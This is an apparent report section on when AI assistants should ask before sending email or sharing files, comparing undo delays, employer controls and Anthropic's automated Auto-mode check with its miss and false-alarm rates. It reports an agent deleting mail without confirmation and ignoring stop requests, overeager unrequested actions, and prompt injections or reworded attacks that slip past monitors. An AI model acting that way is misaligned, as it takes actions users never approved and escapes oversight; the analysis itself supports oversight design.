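Another design delays each message briefly so that a person can cancel it, as Gmail already does on a small scale. After someone presses Send, Gmail shows an Undo button for five seconds by default, and Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains how to extend this to 10, 20 or 30 seconds. University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail holds the message back for those seconds and offers no way to recall it afterwards.

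An Undo Send button helps a person who has just pressed Send and remembers the missing attachment. Its time limit is too short for a message that an assistant sends on its own, since a manager needs half a minute just to read a reply about a budget. The assistant could instead hold each message for an hour and send it unless she cancels. She would save a click, and the client would wait at most an hour for her decision.

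A queue with a time limit sends each draft when the time runs out unless someone stops it, whereas an assistant that asks first holds the draft until someone approves it. With a one-hour limit, a draft queued at the start of a manager's two-hour meeting goes out before the manager can review it. The queue therefore suits messages for which a late reply does more harm than a slightly wrong one.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make an early general argument for checking afterwards in *GoEX*, which presents a prototype system for running AI agents' actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action in advance, particularly when the action is computer code. They therefore propose that the agent act first and the person check later, provided that she can undo the action or that the possible damage is limited.

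To make undoing possible, the software keeps earlier versions or copies, such as a copy of an email it is about to delete. It can also group several actions, so that if one fails, it reverses them all. Where undoing is impossible, Patil and colleagues propose what they call damage confinement, which means restricting what the agent can do. Their example is an assistant with permission to read email but not to send it. So for outgoing mail, even a proposal for checking afterwards ends up close to draft-only access.

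Their main argument is also weaker for email than for code. A programmer may not know what a command will do until it runs, but a manager who reads a draft sees exactly what the client will get. Checking the message after it was sent would tell her little more, and the client would already have it.

Magentic-UI asks for approval depending on whether an action can be undone. Its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The agent scrolls a page without asking and always asks before it uploads a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second AI model decides whether to ask. Six of the 12 people in the trial still thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. Four participants wanted to be asked about payments, and one of those four also mentioned emails.

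### Taking back access to a file

Reversal works better for shared files than for email because the file stays with the firm, and the storage service checks permission when someone tries to open it. If the assistant shares the wrong spreadsheet with a client at 10:00 and the manager withdraws access at 10:05, the mistake does no harm unless the client opened the file in between. An emailed spreadsheet would already be in the client's mailbox. Withdrawing access helps much less once the client has read or copied the file. The undo function in GoEX has the same limit, since it can restore a file's contents but cannot undo their disclosure to someone who has read them.

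Some sharing settings reduce the damage in advance. A view-only link stops the client from changing the figures, which saves repair work, but he can still read them and may be able to copy them. An expiry date ends his access even if nobody remembers to withdraw it, so notes the manager adds in March stay private if his access ended in February. If the date is too early, he has to ask again and she has to approve again. Sharing with a named person stops others from using a forwarded link, but it can also shut out a colleague of his who needs the file.

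If the assistant applies these settings by default, the manager no longer has to choose them for each request, and a wrong choice does less harm. The settings do not help her notice that she is sharing the wrong file. A reasonable rule might let the assistant give named colleagues view-only access for two weeks without asking her, and show her a daily list where she can withdraw any of that access. She would still have to approve access for clients. This is a judgement based on how the settings work, because experiments on approval have not measured their effect.

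### A day of 40 drafts

To compare the options, suppose the manager has draft-only access and receives 40 drafts in a day. Twelve are replies to clients that resemble the budget reply, ten are reminders with the same wording, ten are short notes to colleagues, and eight are acknowledgements to people outside the firm. All of the following inputs are assumptions, though some rest on measurements from other settings:

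- A client reply takes 0.9 minutes to approve and any other draft 0.28 minutes.
- She clicks twice per draft, once to open it and once to send it.
- A notification announces each draft, and half of the notifications interrupt other work, at 64 seconds each.

She then clicks 80 times a day and spends about 40 minutes on approval, including 21 minutes recovering from interruptions. The table shows the effect of each change on its own.

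| Change | Drafts affected | Clicks removed | Minutes removed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in the chat | 40 | 40 | 2.7 | The client's message may be out of sight |
| Show details and combined effect | 12 client replies | 0 | −3.4 | More good drafts refused |
| Review at four set times | 40 | 0 | 17.1 | An hour's wait on average |
| Approve one template | 10 reminders | 18 | 6.4 | One mistake can reach ten people |
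| Standing permission for colleagues | 10 notes | 20 | 8.1 | Nobody reads the notes first |
| Send after an hour unless cancelled | 8 acknowledgements | 16 | 5.1 | Unread drafts go out |

The fuller prompt has a negative saving because it adds 17 seconds to each client reply. That is the difference between the median times for the combined statement and the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study. In the row for set times, the assumption is that each of the four reviews interrupts something. With the template, the manager spends 0.9 minutes on the wording and five seconds on each line of the list. With the delayed acknowledgements, she still reads the queue between other tasks.

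The rows cannot be added together, because several of the changes remove the same interruptions. If the manager adopts all six changes, she clicks 13 times and spends about 21 minutes. Almost two-thirds of that time is spent on the 12 client replies, where a mistake would do the most harm.

Reviewing at set times would alone bring her down to about 23 minutes, and she would still read every message before it went out. The other five changes together remove 67 clicks but save only two more minutes. If she already handles approvals between tasks, she starts from under 19 minutes, and the full set of changes again saves about two. For someone with this much mail, turning off notifications is worth more than giving the assistant permission to send, as long as recipients can wait an hour.

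## Who should decide when to ask: the user, the employer, the model or an automated check?

The manager can choose in the assistant's settings which of her 40 drafts need her approval, or her firm's administrator can set a rule for everyone. The model that writes the drafts can also judge when to stop and ask, and an automated check can now take over that decision. Many products combine several of these methods for the same email.

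For ordinary office mail, the employer is probably best placed to decide which kinds of message need a person's approval, with an automated check working within those rules. There is fairly good evidence for letting such a check decide alone in programming, but nobody seems to have published any for email.

### What experienced users keep for themselves

The manager can set individual tools in Claude to "Always ask", where Anthropic offers that option. She could require a click for the three tools that send mail and leave the search and labelling tools alone. It makes sense for her to decide this, provided she knows the setting exists, because she knows her clients better than an administrator does.

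Some keen users of Auto mode also keep approval for themselves when Claude's output goes to other people. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Kai Zhou, a software engineer at Nuro, uses Auto mode for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he returns to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, made one adjustment to Auto mode, which stops it from approving actions that communicate with other people, such as Slack messages and emails. He does not like Claude to "just act on my behalf" there.

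Vorwerck's article promotes Auto mode, and Anthropic presumably picked customers who liked it, so its praise is weak evidence. The exceptions are more convincing because Anthropic had no obvious reason to include them, but they are the habits of only two engineers. A third, Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto, bases his exception on the risk of damage rather than on the people involved. He checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

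All three made their exceptions in advance, for a whole kind of work. People choose less carefully when an approval request interrupts a job. Most Claude Code users have at some point turned off approval requests, either for shell commands or for everything, and a setting changed in irritation lasts as long as one changed after some thought.

### What the employer can enforce

The employer has its own reason to decide when an assistant must ask, because it will probably be held responsible for what the assistant sends, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. A rule set by an administrator also still applies when a manager is in a hurry.

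Google's settings show how specific such rules can be. Office workers can use Google's Workspace Studio to build automated routines, called flows, without writing code. Flows could at first only draft emails, but since August 2026 they can also send them. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) describes the controls that came with the change. Administrators can switch off particular kinds of step, require users to confirm any step that shares data externally, and suspend all flows at once. A November recap in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another setting, which controls whether flows may share information with other people or change shared files at all.

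On some of Google's more expensive and educational plans, the software can block a flow or make the user review it, depending on which files the flow used and who will be able to see the result. A reply that used only the firm's brochure could then go straight to the client, while one that used a confidential spreadsheet would wait for the manager. This is closer to what she needs than a rule about addresses. But it works only if the software recognises the spreadsheet as confidential, and the leaks that worry Slaughter and May often start with a misfiled document.

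The controls Google announced in November apply to other companies' agents. Where the request for confirmation comes from matters more here than which actions need it. From 1 February 2027, according to Help Net Security, AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive and Calendar through Google-run interfaces that enforce the confirmation. Conventional applications can keep using the older connection.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* reports that Google imposed the requirement because the older connection suited "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An OAuth token is a digital pass that a program receives when a user connects her account. If the program acts only when she clicks, the pass is decent evidence that she wanted the action. An agent that works alone holds the same pass all day, so Google can no longer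 use it to tell whether she wanted a particular email sent.

The assistant's own settings may therefore no longer be final. Gmail treats Claude as an outside agent, so a manager who runs it in Auto mode could still get a confirmation request from Google before an email leaves the firm, if her administrator's policy requires one.

The new interfaces cover the calendar, but neither Help Net Security nor Mynavi News lists a calendar action among those that need confirmation. An agent might therefore accept a client's invitation without the user confirming it.

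According to Mynavi News, the audit log will record users' approvals as well as the agents' actions. A firm could use the log to check whether anyone approves thirty emails in a minute, which would be more informative than the approval rate.

Employers' rules have weaknesses too, partly because the administrator who adds a confirmation step doesn't have to click through it. If 50 employees each confirm ten short internal notes a day, at the 17 seconds assumed earlier, the rule takes nearly two and a half hours of staff time a day. Each employee loses less than three minutes of that, so there may be no complaints.

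Many employers will also decide by leaving the settings alone. By default, Google's own work agents can ask for access to all of a firm's Google data unless administrators set a narrower limit. OpenAI's workspace agents, which a team builds once and then shares, can pause for permission before they send an email or add a calendar event. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* quotes OpenAI as saying "you can require" this. If nobody does, colleagues who use the agent later may not know there was a choice.

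### What the makers tell their models

The model's advantage over the others is that it has the details of the task in front of it. When the assistant picks the newer of two spreadsheets with similar names, neither the administrator nor the manager knows that it had to guess. A good model would ask the administrator which one she meant.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, treats needless check-ins on simple tasks as a form of excessive caution. It also calls for special care before destructive actions, on the grounds that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then. On long jobs, Claude should look for ways to avoid idle waiting, such as asking the user a question and working on something else until she answers, or making choices that she can easily reverse.

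The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent, puts more weight on scope. Under its September 2025 version, a model working on its own should stay within limits it has agreed with the user, such as which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. It should also keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse.

Both documents support letting the assistant send the manager's acknowledgements without asking, and having it ask before sending an email that offers a refund. This fits the arguments for the approval step, but it depends on the model judging its own action correctly. That judgement fails in most of the cases the step exists for. An overeager assistant classifies its action as helpful, and one misled by a prompt injection treats the attacker's request as part of its job.

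### Why "ask first" is weaker than a block

A user can try telling the assistant to ask before it does anything. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. By her account on X, she told it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she confirmed. This had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails without asking. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

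Yue blamed the size of the real mailbox. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. She believed that the summary had left out her instruction. The account comes from her posts, and outsiders could not easily check the cause, but her explanation is plausible. An instruction is only part of the text the model reads, so it can drop out or a later passage can outweigh it.

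A technical block works even if the model fails to follow its instructions. *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval* (2026) describes an agent that writes tutorials and can publish them. The written instructions tell the model to show the user its finished draft and ask for approval, and the description of the publishing function includes a note that confirmation is required. Both are only text for the model to read. A separate line of code sets "RequireConfirmation" to "true", which makes the surrounding software hold the action until the user agrees.

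With such a block, Yue would have received an approval request before she lost any mail. The block would have helped less if one click could approve deleting several hundred messages, so it also needs a sensible limit on what a single approval covers.

A block on sending also has to cover every way the agent can send. If a firm removes the send function from the Gmail connector but lets the agent use a browser with Gmail open, the agent can still click Send there.

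### How Anthropic's automated check reaches a decision

In an automated check, software holds an action while a second model judges whether to release it. Anthropic describes the check it designed for Claude Code in some detail.

Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project. For everything else, the second model receives the user's messages and the actions Claude has proposed or taken. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations because they could lead the second model to a bad decision, for instance if Claude claimed that the user had implicitly agreed.

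Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read from what the second model sees, since an attacker would plant instructions there. If a file tells Claude to post the firm's passwords to a web address and Claude tries to do so, the second model can still block the action because it can detect that passwords are about to go to an address the user did not mention. A separate scanner checks what Claude reads and attaches a warning when a passage looks like an attack.

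Anthropic also tested the check with other inputs. It did worse on a set of real overeager actions when the inputs included Claude's explanations and the file contents. Given only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The check runs in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it allows the action, Claude proceeds. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

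Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what the second stage gains and loses.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but the check then lets through about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four.

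In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR", which does not mention the risky step of overwriting shared history. Similarly, an AI assistant in an office might offer a client a discount after a manager writes "sort out the budget with the client". Anthropic reworded the check's instructions to try to fix this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

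### How far to trust the figures

With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes actions that an employee refused at the time, so it consists partly of cases that people caught, and the 17% miss rate cannot show whether the check does better than a person. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

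The August results look better. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that most of the 1,053 testers approved. Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic adjusted the check in response, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never had access to.

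Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection attacks, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. Without the automated check, Anthropic's latest models still resisted almost all attacks, which succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. In the same test, a check made a larger difference for OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's own automated review. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a newer version of its review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

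Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode, and the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. These figures do not give the risk in an ordinary session. If blocked attempts tend to get a session flagged, many flagged Auto mode sessions would involve no harm, which would partly explain the lower share.

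False alarms alone could explain why the check refused something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Vorwerck presents that figure as evidence that the check is useful, but if each session had about 26 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce a mistaken refusal in a tenth of all sessions, even if Claude never tried anything harmful.

### 50,000 emails, 100 of them harmful

All these figures come from coding, as Anthropic cautions about its August data. No comparable rates for outgoing email appear to be public. It is still useful to work out what the coding figures would mean if they applied to email.

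Suppose a firm's assistants write 50,000 emails in a year, and 100 of those emails would do harm if sent. In the table, a flagged message stays blocked, and a person takes 0.9 minutes to read one email, the same as for the budget reply.

| Who decides | Harmful emails sent | Good emails stopped | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 13.6%, like the testers | 86 | Unknown | 750 hours |
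| A person who catches a third, like the doctors | 67 | Unknown | 750 hours |
| The check, both stages | 17 | About 200 | None |
| The check, first stage alone | 7 | About 4,240 | None |

With both stages, the check stops 83 harmful emails and about 200 harmless ones. Seven out of ten stopped emails are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate seems tiny. Someone will want to find and release the harmless ones, and reading all 283 takes a little over four hours.

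If the manager can release emails that the check has stopped, her attention matters again, because she will release some of the harmful ones. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved between 24% and 55% of the unsafe requests, depending on the prompt. At those rates, she would release 20 to 46 of the 83 harmful emails the check stopped, and the total sent would rise from 17 to between 37 and 63. She may do better, since she knows the check stopped the email and can read why. In programming, Anthropic avoids part of this problem with "hard denies", which are actions the check is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave Auto mode or run the command herself.

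A firm could also use only the first stage, which errs toward flagging, and give everything it flags to a person. Before Auto mode existed, Zhou built a similar system at Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person in Slack. In the example, the first stage would flag about 4,050 more emails than the full check and catch ten more harmful ones. Reading the extra emails would take about 61 hours, or six hours for each additional harmful email, assuming the reader recognised all ten. That time would be worth spending to stop a leaked salary list, but not to correct a wrong meeting time.

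### Why email may be harder to check

Sending data outside the project is unusual in programming, and by default Anthropic's check treats everything outside the user's current code repository as untrusted. Managers, however, routinely email their firm's information to outsiders. If the check treated every such email as a possible leak, it would stop far more than 0.4% of them. If Anthropic loosened the rule to avoid this, the check would probably miss more real leaks.

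The harm is also harder to recognise. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous on its own, while an email with the wrong total reads just like one with the right total. The check would need the spreadsheet to catch the error, but Claude Code's design deliberately keeps file contents from it. Anthropic admits that if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude names a particular job, the check cannot determine whether Claude looked the name up or made it up. It also could not determine whether a delivery date came from the contractor's email or was made up. Anthropic may have changed the design for its office apps, but it has not published error rates for them.

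Email could be easier to check automatically in some respects, because software can compare the recipient's address with the thread and the firm's contacts. An automated check should catch a message to a stranger with another client's figures attached more reliably than a person, who gets tired. So the check may do well on prompt injection and unfamiliar recipients, but poorly on honest factual mistakes, which are probably the more common problem in an office.

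The manager and the check would then miss different things. The testers who reviewed dangerous commands added almost nothing to the check, presumably because they had no information it lacked. The manager knows that this client dislikes being chased and that the March figures are out of date, so her approval might add more to a check than the testers' did, though nobody has measured this.

### Should the check be the default?

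Anthropic chose an automated check for many of its users in October, when it announced Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps. Its main argument is that a default should suit what people do. Most approve nearly everything, and many turn the requests off, so a consistent automated check is likely to protect them better than approvals they give without thinking. It also saves them time. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code use, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

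The figures for the 50,000 emails support this for most mail. Suppose that sending a harmful email wastes 100 hours, and that the check has stopped all but 17. A person who then reads all 50,000 emails spends 750 hours. She saves about 230 hours if she catches 13.6% of the 17, and about 570 if she catches a third.

The result changes if she reads only the messages most likely to cause harm. In the day of 40 drafts, 30% were replies to clients. If all 17 remaining harmful emails were among the 15,000 client replies, reading just those would take 225 hours. She would break even at the testers' rate and save more than twice what she spent at the doctors' rate. On these assumptions, it would make sense for the assistant to ask before sending client mail by default and leave the rest to the automated check, which is close to what Magnussen set up for himself.

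An automated check also has the same weaknesses at every firm that uses it, whereas what managers overlook varies from person to person and day to day. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the check can use that wording against all of those firms. The check's maker can fix the fault for everyone at once, but only after someone has noticed it.

Mistakes that the check misses also affect clients and colleagues. In programming, Claude's work usually goes through version control and a colleague's review before it could harm anyone. A sent email has neither safeguard, which is a good reason to ask for better evidence before making the same setting standard for email.

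The rollout also gives Enterprise customers more warning than Team customers, who need it more. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before Auto mode became their default. On Team plans, it became the default for new sessions within a week or so of the announcement. A small architecture firm on a Team plan may have nobody who reads product updates. Its account owner can still require approval before Claude sends email or shares a file, but first has to learn that the default has changed.
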